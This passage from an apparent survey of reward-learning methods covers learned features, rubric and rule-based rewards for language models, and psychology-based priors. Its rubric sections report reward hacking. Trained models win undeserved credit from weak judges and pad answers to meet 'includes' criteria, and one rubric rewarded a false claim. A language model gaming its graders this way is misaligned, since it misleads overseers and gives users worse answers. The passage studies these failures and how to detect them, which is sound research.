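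Horter's group mentions loss aversion as one of the distortions that may affect people's preferences, while *KTO* builds it into the training objective. Building in a bias makes sense when it reflects what people want. If losing a file upsets people more than gaining an equally useful one pleases them, an assistant should take extra care not to delete files. But if annotators misjudge Linda's chances of being a bank teller, it helps no one for the assistant to repeat their mistake. A designer therefore has to decide whether a bias is an error or part of what people want before choosing an approach. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people said risks paternalism.

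## The case for building reward from named features

A choice rule describes how people get from what they want to what they choose, but it doesn't specify what form those wants take. Some researchers instead build structure into the reward, which represents what people want. They define the reward in terms of properties that people can name, such as how close a robot's arm comes to a laptop, and learn the rest from human data. Sometimes the rest is only a weight for each property. It can also include a curve showing how the reward changes with the property, or even how to measure the property.

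If its shape is right, such a reward should need less data than a neural network that works from raw inputs. Naming the properties also lets designers ask people about them and lets users read and dispute them.

### Teaching one feature at a time

Someone who wants a robot arm to carry coffee without passing over her laptop might guide the arm around it once. A network that learns from raw positions could fit that path with many different rewards, such as one that favors curved paths or one that only keeps the cup upright. Ruling these out takes many more demonstrations in varied scenes. In *Inducing structure in reward learning by learning features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) have her first teach the robot what "near the laptop" means. The robot then learns how much being near the laptop matters.

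She teaches the feature with short movements called feature traces. She places the robot's hand above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it away until the distance seems comfortable. The feature should weaken or stay the same throughout the movement. She doesn't have to give any position a number, which people do unreliably. A neural network then learns how strong the feature is in every state, using the Bradley-Terry model with states in place of answers.

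Training treats each pair of states in a trace as a comparison in which the earlier state has more of the feature. Traces in the main experiments averaged 31 states, and a trace of that length gives 465 comparisons. Training also pushes the feature values at the start of all traces towards one shared value and those at the end towards another. If a trace has to start where the feature is at only half its maximum strength, the person providing it can enter that as a percentage.

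The reward is a weighted sum of the features. The robot can learn the weights from demonstrations or from a person's pushes on its arm. After a push, the robot compares the new path with the one it had planned and adjusts the weight of whichever feature changed most.

Bobu and colleagues compared this method with deep inverse reinforcement learning, in which a network learns the whole reward from demonstrations. They gave the network more data. In tests where the robot was missing one feature, the network got ten demonstrations averaging 61 states, while the method got a correction and ten traces about half as long as the demonstrations. In tests where the robot started with no features and had to learn three, the network got 30 demonstrations, or about 1,900 states, while the method got 30 traces and 3 demonstrations, or about 1,100 states.

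With one feature missing, feature teaching produced a reward closer to the true one at every amount of data, and extra demonstrations didn't reliably improve the network's reward. Starting from nothing, the network eventually did well when only height above the table mattered, but it fell behind when the true reward combined two or three features. The tests favoured feature teaching in that every true reward was a weighted sum of features. The researchers also found it surprisingly hard to train a feature on positions and orientations together, because the network picked up accidental correlations between them. They therefore used one or the other, so someone still had to decide which measurements could matter.

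The method also depends on good teaching. Twelve novices with technical backgrounds taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, because the pandemic ruled out using the real one. Their features were far better than random ones. When the robot needed only one of these features, it still learned a better reward than the network did from expert demonstrations on the real arm. But when it had to build the whole reward from the novices' features, it no longer did so reliably better than the network. Bobu and colleagues suspect that using a mouse was part of the reason.

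### Asking which features mattered

Feature teaching suits a robot that someone can move by hand. When people compare options instead, a designer can ask them the reasons for their choices. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) use the example of a forager choosing between mushrooms that differ in texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. They ask which mushroom is better overall, which has the better colour, which has the better smell, and so on. The training loss gives the feature answers and the overall choices equal weight.

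The method also uses people's descriptions of what mattered to their choice, including what they leave out. If someone says she chose a mushroom for its colour and shape, its weight presumably didn't matter, and she would have chosen the same way if the two mushrooms' weights were swapped. The method adds that swapped comparison to the training data with the same answer. If she mentions two features and the mushrooms differ in the other four, swapping every possible combination of those four yields 15 additional comparisons.

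This pushes the weights of unmentioned features towards zero. Suppose the chosen mushroom's colour puts it ahead by a and its weight puts it ahead by b. The reward model predicts the original choice from a + b and the swapped one from a − b. For any given a, the total loss on the two choices is lowest when b is zero.

However, people may care about a feature they don't mention. A forager who worries a great deal about poison won't bring it up when comparing two harmless mushrooms. Peng and colleagues therefore swap only the values that appear in the comparison. Both mushrooms stay harmless, so the model doesn't learn to ignore poison.

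In simulations, combining feature questions with swapped comparisons required the fewest examples to learn an accurate reward. The advantage was greatest when only one of the six features mattered. The combination also beat plain comparisons on a flight-booking task with eight features, where GPT-4 extracted the relevant features from people's own descriptions, such as a request for the longest stop and the fewest stops.

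The researchers then tested the mushroom task on 36 people, in three groups of 12. The results matched the simulations, but the participants were applying a reward that the researchers had given them. This shows that people can report which features matter when someone has just told them. Reporting the reasons behind one's own tastes is harder. It is also unclear how much effort rating features takes. People who rated every feature found the task harder and took longer than people who only compared mushrooms. Those who rated every feature and also wrote descriptions had more to do, but they did not differ significantly from the group that only compared mushrooms, which may be chance with groups this small.

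Some preferences don't divide into features. Peng and colleagues mention someone who prefers footballs to basketballs but has no view on bounciness, colour or size. Swapping feature values is also much easier for mushrooms, where a program can exchange two numbers in a table, than for text, where exchanging the toxicity of two answers means rewriting them.

### Soft constraints

Designers can also encourage a reward to take a particular form without requiring it. *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2022) does this with a framework called PRIOR. A network learns a reward for every step from people's choices between clips, as in Christiano and colleagues' work. Extra terms in the loss penalise rewards that depart from an expected pattern, but strong enough evidence can still override the pattern.

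A person's choice between two eight-step clips doesn't reveal which steps decided it, so PRIOR uses two models to estimate which steps deserve the credit. The first learns to predict the end of a clip from the earlier steps, and training pushes the reward to follow the importance this model gives each step. The second predicts the person's choice from both clips, and the steps that most affect its prediction should get the largest share of the reward. Both models take named statements, such as "at the top edge", as input.

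Verma and Metcalf tested this in an eight-by-eight grid, where the agent had to travel from one corner to the opposite one. A simulated teacher that never made mistakes supplied the choices. PRIOR needed 40 comparisons to learn a reward that got the agent to the goal, while PEBBLE, the existing method it builds on, needed 96.

Much of this difference came from the sign of the reward. After 40 comparisons, PEBBLE's reward increased towards the goal, but it was positive everywhere, so an agent could keep collecting reward by never reaching the goal. When the researchers forced all rewards to be zero or less, both methods produced the best behaviour. PRIOR's reward was still closer to the true one, with a distance of 0.54 compared with 0.82, but a designer who knew only that each step should lose points could have fixed the behaviour without PRIOR. One of the eight named statements also identified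 the corner containing the goal. The result therefore shows that well-chosen names help in a small world, but it is weaker evidence about worlds where choosing them is difficult.

The researchers report similar benefits in a variant of the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game. A successor, *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024), extended the approach to robot arms and walking robots, where it sped up learning and improved the final behaviour. The method assumes that moments important for predicting the world are also important to people, though the paper acknowledges that different people may care about different moments.

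### From axioms to a formula

Feature questions and soft constraints mainly reduce the amount of data needed. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) instead use named features to recover the rule a person follows when making a decision. They study decisions about which of two patients should get a donated kidney. In earlier interviews, some people said they cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. A single weight per dependent can't represent that rule. A neural network could learn it, but nobody could tell from the network what the rule was.

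Psychologists often describe such decisions in two stages. People first edit each feature, for example by ignoring it, reducing it to yes or no, or giving less and less credit for each additional unit. They then combine the edited features to pick a winner. Cousins and colleagues derive a model of this kind from five axioms about someone choosing between two options:

1. The order in which the options appear makes no difference.
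2. The chance of choosing A over B and the chance of choosing B over C are together enough to calculate the chance of choosing A over C.
3. For any option and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is another option that the person would pass over for it with exactly that probability. This is a technical condition.
4. If two changes to an option affect different features, the effect of making both follows from the effects of making each alone.
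5. The same holds as in the fourth axiom, except that a few context features may alter how the others count.

The first three axioms imply that every option has a score, h, and that choices depend only on the difference between scores. Adding the fourth makes the score a sum with one term per feature:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(h₁(A₁) − h₁(B₁) + h₂(A₂) − h₂(B₂) + …)

Here A₁ is the value of A's first feature, h₁ is the editing rule for that feature, and σ (sigma) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Replacing the fourth axiom with the fifth lets each editing rule depend on the context features.

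If σ is the logistic curve, this is the Bradley-Terry model with an additive reward, and the second axiom means that log odds add. Someone who picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time has log odds of 1 in each case. Their log odds for A over C are then 2, which means they pick A 88% of the time. Cousins and colleagues prove that σ must be logistic if we also assume that adding a third option never changes the relative odds of the first two. If every editing rule is also a straight line, the model becomes ordinary logistic regression.

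Cousins and colleagues present their axioms as much weaker than those of classical choice theory, and say that the second doesn't assume a single underlying utility. But the first three together do imply a single score, so they exclude circular preferences. Some simple human rules are circular. Tallying, in which a person counts how many features favour each option, is one of them:

| Patient | Dependents | Years of life gained | Years waiting |
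|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 30 | 3 |

Suppose A beats B on dependents and years gained, B beats C on dependents and waiting time, and C beats A on years gained and waiting time. Someone who only tallies the features each option wins on will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. No set of scores can reproduce all three choices. The researchers simulated five decision-makers with different rules, including this one, and their model predicted the other four, but not the tallier, better than logistic regression and a small neural network did.

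### The kidney decisions

The real data came from two earlier studies, with 15 and 40 participants. Patients in the first study differed in dependents, decades of life gained, alcoholic drinks per day and past crimes. Those in the second differed in elderly dependents, years of life gained, years waiting, working hours after the transplant and obesity. After removing repeated questions, the researchers had about 383 answers per person in the first study and 330 in the second. They fitted a separate model to each person, training it on 70% of the answers and testing it on the rest. They also required each feature to count in one direction only, so a model could not count extra drinks against a patient in one comparison and in a patient's favour in another.

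| Model | Accuracy, first study | Accuracy, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Small neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Neural network score with Bradley-Terry rule | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 |

The two-stage model was no more accurate than logistic regression in the first study and barely more accurate in the second, where individual accuracies typically varied by about 0.05 around the average. These results give little reason to prefer curved editing rules to straight lines for prediction. Both models add up named features, and in the second study both did better than the neural networks, which had only about 230 training answers per person. This supports adding up features when data are scarce.

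The curves are useful for what they reveal about a person's rule. The researchers' main example is participant P4, whose two-stage model showed that dependents and drinks mattered most and past crimes hardly at all. Having one dependent instead of none made a large difference, but a second added little. Extra decades of life counted only for patients with no dependents. Logistic regression found which features mattered and which didn't, but it missed the jump at the first dependent and the condition on decades of life. A decision tree found both, but didn't show that crimes were irrelevant.

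A reward model built from P4's answers would therefore treat a childless patient's prospects differently from a parent's. P4 could look at the curves and say whether that was intended, but nobody asked. The two-stage model predicted P4's choices with an accuracy of 0.78, against 0.76 for logistic regression and 0.70 for the tree, and its 0.02 lead over logistic regression is smaller than the variation between repeated tests. The number of dependents also took only three values in that study, so the editing rule has just two steps, and the apparent threshold means that the second step is much smaller than the first.

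The evidence is better for simulated decision-makers, whose rules the researchers knew. One gave patients a point for having dependents and a second point for having waited more than six years. The learned curves rose where these rules added points, and the model's accuracy was 0.76, compared with 0.74 for logistic regression. Cousins and colleagues say user studies are still needed to test whether people understand and trust the models.

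People seem to want this kind of fit. *Position*, a 2026 paper, argues that AI systems should reason as their users do. In its survey, many users called this "essential" when an AI's reasons mattered to them. It is less clear which reasoning a system should copy. Cousins and colleagues take their axioms to describe how people would like to decide, but people's actual choices sometimes violate them. A model that satisfies the axioms may therefore correct a person's inconsistencies without any check on which of the conflicting choices the person would stand by.

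### Features that nobody named

The main objection to named features is that people care about things no one thought to list. Bobu (2023), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, argues that a complete list may be impossible because what matters varies between people, homes and tasks. Almost any designer would remember that a robot should keep a coffee cup upright, but fewer would think to keep the cup away from an expensive laptop, and users differ on how close is too close.

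A missing feature can also distort the weights of the included ones. Suppose a robot's reward has features only for height and cup angle, and its user lifts the arm over the edge of the table to keep it away from her laptop. The robot may infer that she likes the cup held high, and then hold cups high even in rooms with no laptop.

Even a complete list of features can fail if the designer combines them badly. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) adds a learned correction to a reward fixed in advance. In one test, a language model wrote the fixed reward for a simulated walking robot. It correctly included forward speed, upright posture and height, but it penalised walking faster than 1 metre per second and standing taller than 1.2 metres, though the task allowed both. The fixed reward therefore favoured not walking, and the learned correction first had to cancel part of it.

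Advocates reply that the list doesn't have to be final. A robot can notice when its features explain someone's behaviour badly and ask for another. In the method that Bobu and colleagues use, the robot looks at the push a person gave and calculates the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Its confidence in its features is

β proportional to 1 / (strength of the actual push² − strength of the gentlest push²)

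This β serves as the rationality parameter, but a low value is now evidence that the robot's features are inadequate rather than that the person is unreliable. If she pushed with a strength of 3 and the gentlest equivalent push is 2.9, the difference between the squares is 0.59. If the gentlest equivalent push is 1, the difference is 8 and the confidence is about 14 times lower. In the second case, most of her effort went into something the robot can't represent, so it asks for feature traces before changing any weights.

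Language can make adding features easier. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), users describe in words what the robot has overlooked, and their demonstrations then set the weights. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses an instruction to identify which of five features a demonstration was about. A reward model that was simply given the instruction as input still learned accidental patterns.

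Other methods look for listed features that people have taught badly. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) relies on demonstrators keeping a feature steady when they attend to it. If the distance to the laptop varies widely between demonstrations, the robot says it is unsure about laptops and asks for a demonstration that deals with them. This recovered the reward significantly better than asking at random. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of signal to choose which comparisons to show people. Both can find a neglected feature, but *Asking Smarter Questions* explicitly assumes a list of candidates, and variation in a listed feature can't reveal an unlisted one.

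A bad fit is also an unreliable sign of a missing feature, because a clumsy push looks much like a push about a feature the robot lacks. The opposite error is more serious, because a missing feature may cause no misfit at all. If the laptop is always at the left end of the table during training, a robot that has a feature for left-right position can explain every correction perfectly. It will have high confidence in its features and no reason to ask about a missing one until someone moves the laptop.

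Even when the alarm works, someone still has to supply the missing feature. Bobu and colleagues told their participants which features to teach, so the study doesn't show that people can identify a missing one themselves. The researchers also expect that people wouldn't know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort. For text, even a feature with an agreed name has to be measured, and rubric-based methods usually use another language model to do this.

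## The case for rules and rubrics in training language models

In rubric-based training, one language model, called the judge, grades another's answers against a rubric, which is a list of criteria written by people or by a model. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a formula combines these judgements into a reward. Anyone can read the criteria and the formula, as with a hand-written reward, but the judgements come from a learned network. The verifiable rewards used in mathematics are the simplest case, with one criterion that a program can check.

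Advocates also expect narrow questions to produce better judgements. Mu, Helyar and colleagues observed in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) that language models are more accurate when deciding whether a text contains an apology than when rating it against a long policy.

### A rubric with numbers

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives a total of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 to avoid overcorrecting. The table below shows five of the rubric's seven criteria, with their original weights, and two invented answers. Answer A carefully calculates the 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains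 why, but shows no calculation.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the total amount | 5 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | No | Yes |
| Explains why to correct only part of the deficit at first | 4 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 3 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | Yes | No |

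The reward is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Answer A gets 11/20, or 0.55, and answer B gets 9/20, or 0.45. Training on this reward would favour A, which gives the patient five times the recommended dose. If the designer raises the weight of the dose criterion from 5 to 7, the answers tie. At a weight of 10, A gets 11/25, or 0.44, and B gets 14/25, or 0.56.

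A wins under the original weights because a weighted sum lets an answer offset a critical failure by meeting easier criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes an alternative in which some criteria form a group and earn credit only if all of them are met. Suppose the dose and the three calculation criteria form a group worth their combined weight of 16. A then gets 0 and B gets 4/20, or 0.20. A's arithmetic no longer offsets its dangerous dose, but B also loses its credit for the right dose.

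### Rule-based rewards and named attributes

Mu and colleagues at OpenAI wanted a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones. They found it hard to convey this through annotators' comparisons. For messages about self-harm, some annotators preferred answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. The first model they trained on human safety data refused every harmless request in the evaluation, because the data contained too few examples in which such refusals ranked low.

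The team broke its policy down into true-or-false statements, such as that an answer refuses the request or that it criticises the user. A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true. The safety reward was a weighted sum of these probabilities, which the team added to the score of an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness.

For each request, a language model writes four answers of different quality. If the request is dangerous, then under the policy a polite refusal ranks above a judgemental one, and an answer that complies ranks last. An algorithm looks for weights that put each better answer at least 1 point above each worse one. The method needed human labels for only 518 answers, which the researchers used to improve the judge's instructions.

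When people who knew the policy evaluated the trained models, the results were:

| Training data | Answers with no unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it weights safety and usefulness equally. A developer who considers one dangerous answer much worse than one needless refusal could reasonably prefer the model trained on human safety data. The method also depends on a capable judge. The largest judge got 94% of the statements right on the labelled answers, and the smallest got 44%.

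A reward model can also score answers on several named attributes and learn how to weigh them. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced one such model, ArmoRM, which has 8 billion parameters and, according to *reward-lens* (2026), 19 attributes. The weights change with the prompt, so correctness can count for more in one question than in another. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. Prompt-dependent weights are plausible given that Oprea and Bâra found their named features had weak individual effects and influenced preferences through their interactions. But a network computes these weights, so a developer can't set them by editing a line.

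### Rubrics compared with single scores

Gunjal and colleagues, at Scale AI, had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, guided by a reference answer. They then used the rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Compared with training on a single score from 1 to 10 from the same judge, the best rubric method improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Both figures are relative improvements, and neither involves a reward model trained on human comparisons.

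The reference answers account for part of the improvement. In a smaller experiment, the HealthBench scores were:

| What the judge used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and a rubric written from a reference answer added 12. Gunjal and colleagues write that even the weakest rubric method significantly surpassed the reference answer, but the difference was only 0.3 points. In the best method in their main experiments, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score instead of using a weighted sum. This suggests that the list of criteria was more useful than the formula for combining them. The criteria also had to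 fit the question, since using the same list for every question did worse.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared checklists with trained reward models in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They collected 130,000 instructions that real users had given to chatbots. For each instruction, smaller models wrote answers of varying quality, and a 72-billion-parameter model listed the ways an answer could fail and weighted each item by importance from 0 to 100. The same model then scored new answers 25 times on each item, and the researchers averaged the scores. Where a program could check an item, such as whether a word appears, the program's result also counted. The team used the weighted averages to decide which of two answers was better, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these pairs with direct preference optimisation.

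In the table, IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a model follows specific instructions. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use more general requests.

| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model, 27 billion parameters | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
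| ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| 72-billion-parameter judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| The same judge with checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence for checklists, because both use the same judge and the checklist improved every result. The evidence against reward models is weaker than the paper's title implies. Skywork was better on general requests, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, and the checklist method had the advantage of a much larger judge. The checklist method also used a lot of computation, taking about four days on eight high-end graphics processors to score the answers.

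Checklists were correct on 71.4% of RewardBench's safety comparisons, compared with 93.0% for the reward model Skywork and 90.5% for the reward model ArmoRM. They also did worse than Skywork on difficult chat comparisons. A method can therefore be less accurate at ranking existing pairs and still be more useful for training.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports that Rubicon-Preview, a 30-billion-parameter model trained with rubrics, by contrast improved on Arena-Hard but got worse on IFEval, which tests instruction following. Viswanathan and colleagues built their checklists from the user's instructions, so it makes sense that their model improved most at following instructions. Rubrics that emphasise other qualities could easily neglect this skill.

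### When the judge gives too much credit

A judge is a learned model, so it can have the same weaknesses as a single-score reward model. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random error. The bias might favour long or flattering answers.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of the rise in a judge's scores during training was undeserved. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria the model had just started to get credit for and calculated the share of that credit, by weight, that three more advanced models all rejected.

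| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the new credit was therefore undeserved by the panel's standard. The panel can be wrong too, but its members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another. The model trained with the weak judge also peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as their judge, so some of the reward their models earned may also have been undeserved.

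The mistakes were of three kinds. In 36% of about 53,000 cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a vague match. The strong judge made about one-seventh as many mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions. Writing criteria that each require only one thing might also reduce the mistakes.

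Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training that takes fewer resources. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how likely it was to write them with the rubric and without it. The two probabilities get closer as the model learns what the rubric rewards. This closeness correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97, so developers could stop training when the gap stops narrowing. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead has a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers every 20 steps and checks whether the two judges' scores diverge. A constant difference between the scores wouldn't count as a sign of gaming.

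### Meeting the criteria with a worse answer

Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel to compare the original medical model with the version trained using the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 higher than the original on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness.

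The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, while only 8.6% rewarded them for being correct or avoiding something. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) quotes one criterion that an answer can meet by advising the user to consult a healthcare provider. A model can add this advice to every answer without any reasoning about safety. During training, answers got longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues present this explanation as a correlation because they didn't train a model on rubrics with a different balance.

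The result also makes improvements on HealthBench less convincing, because 76.1% of the benchmark's weight also goes to criteria that reward a response for including something. Gunjal and colleagues' improvement on multiple-choice questions doesn't have this weakness, but it was much smaller.

One remedy is to add criteria about what to avoid, but good ones are difficult to write. Gunjal and colleagues got the same HealthBench score, 37.2%, with and without pitfall criteria written by a language model. They suggest that writing useful pitfall criteria requires anticipating how a model will fail. Viswanathan and colleagues found that models sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer in an early version of their method, so they added a criterion to every checklist requiring a direct response with no irrelevant material and a suitable tone.

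*RubricArmor* (2026) searches for such failures before they appear in training. One language model tries to write an answer that gets full marks despite a serious defect. If a separate judge confirms the defect, the answer is used to repair the rubric. This could find loopholes that no author anticipated, but only if the judge detects the defect. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) gives an example of a loophole that such a search can find. On a question that the available evidence could not settle, a rubric written by a language model gave a false claim of a 0.0% probability 64 points more than an honest answer.

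### What the weights leave unsaid

Most recent work on gaming has focused on the criteria. According to *EvoRS* (2026), several methods now update the criteria during training but generally leave the rule for combining them unchanged. That rule still includes decisions about what matters. Gunjal and colleagues chose their training weights by hand: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. With these weights, the dangerous answer about bicarbonate would score 0.59 and the safe one 0.41.

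In one experiment, removing the importance labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%. Weights may therefore make little difference on average, but on a few questions they could still determine whether a dangerous answer scores highest.

Learning the weights from people's choices would not settle whose priorities the weights should reflect. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds that annotators often disagree about how long an answer should be, how it should be formatted and when a model should refuse. A single weight for brevity will suit only some of them. Mu and colleagues avoid the question of whose priorities to use by assuming that the relevant people have already agreed on a policy.

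### Reasons and causes

Rubrics look like models of human judgment because their criteria resemble the reasons people give for their choices. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), annotators explained their preferences in a sentence or two, and the researchers matched words such as "accurate" to attributes such as correctness. But people may not know why they chose what they did. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and people cited differences that did not exist.

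In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested something similar with 50 people who compared chatbot answers. On some trials, the page that asked for their reasons presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. They failed to report 91% of these swaps. One person had chosen a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the person praised it as "specific and accurate". The explanations for unnoticed swaps were as long as those for real choices and took as long to write.

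This shows that a convincing explanation doesn't prove that the stated reason caused the choice, but not that people's reasons are usually invented. The page didn't show the two answers side by side, the texts were unfamiliar, and some people's explanations still matched their original choice. Many people may have had only a weak preference, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels just 56% of the time.

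Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people can describe their choices well under other conditions. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much each attribute had mattered. On average, the reported weights correlated with the weights that best explained each person's choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and at 0.57 in a study of films. Without the people who had used only one attribute, the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen all the choices, so they were probably not just inferring their reasons from what they had done.

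These findings support asking people about weights when someone has already listed the attributes. A chatbot's answer comes with no such list, and people may not judge its attributes separately. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) suggests that even ratings of individual qualities can be biased, for example because a confident tone makes a claim seem more likely to be true. A weighted sum also poorly describes the way many people choose. Only 40% of the participants in Morris and colleagues' studies weighed all the attributes and added them up. The rest used shortcuts, such as considering only the most important attribute.

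Language models wrote most of the rubrics in these experiments, using reference answers or likely failures rather than people's explanations of their choices. These rubrics are better understood as standards for judging answers than as theories of how people choose, so their criteria can be good even if they don't explain people's choices. For example, adding each pair's position in the display to a rubric for stockings would help it predict which pair people pick, but would make it a worse measure of the stockings' quality.

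## The case for starting from what psychology says people value

Some researchers want a system to start with expectations about what people want in general. They argue that human wants aren't arbitrary, since almost everyone avoids pain and few people walk further than they need to. A system that treats every possible reward function as equally likely has to learn from data what we already know about people.

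One way to value a prior is to count the observations it replaces. If two options differ in reward by 1 and someone chooses with a beta of 1, each of her choices shifts the odds on which she prefers by a factor of 2.7. A prior that favours the truth by 20 to 1 therefore replaces three consecutive choices of the better option. On average it replaces six or seven choices, because she picks the worse option 27% of the time. If the prior favours the wrong answer by 20 to 1, the system needs the same number of choices to cancel it.

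### Drives shared with other mammals

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. They propose that a system start with the mammalian part and learn the rest by observing people. They take their list of mammalian drives from affective neuroscience, which studies the brain circuits behind emotions. Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven distinguish seven emotional systems in mammals: seeking (which drives exploration), rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief at separation, and play. Their circuits lie mostly below the cortex, in regions that differ less between species than the cortex does.

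The argument for using these drives is about safety as well as efficiency. A system that acts while it is still learning can do damage before it has seen enough examples, so a prior that lets it learn from fewer examples also reduces the damage. Sarma and Hay imagine a household robot that correctly works out that the family pet is nutritious and cooks it, because nobody told the robot that the family loved the animal.

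It's unclear how much the seven systems would help this robot. Building in care might help it predict that people form attachments, but it would also have to learn that this family is attached to the dog and not to the chicken in the fridge. Sarma and Hay point out that on a farm, the same animal can be both companion and food. The distinction depends on culture and personal history, which the robot would still have to learn.

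Nobody has built such a system. Turning a list of seven drives into a prior would require specifying, for example, how strongly people weigh fear against care and which events trigger each. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, revised the division without adding these details. They separated the drives that all mammals share from human elaborations of them, such as gift giving and storytelling, and from the products of deliberation and culture. Sarma and Hay had also suggested inferring goals from videos of people and from videos of other mammals, then comparing the two. This test would show how much of human motivation the shared drives account for, but it needs inverse reinforcement learning that works on ordinary video.

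### An innate reward function

Steven Byrnes also starts from the brain, but while Sarma and Hay want a system that finds out what people care about, he wants to know how to build one that itself cares about people. In 2025 he called for a field of reward function design to study this question. By his count, a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning has a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be, and the rest is about how to maximise it.

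In his account, the human brain has an innate reward function, located mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. Other parts of the brain learn from these rewards to judge plans in advance. These learned judgements, which he calls the value function, can conflict with the rewards that shaped them. For example, many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking it would be rewarding.

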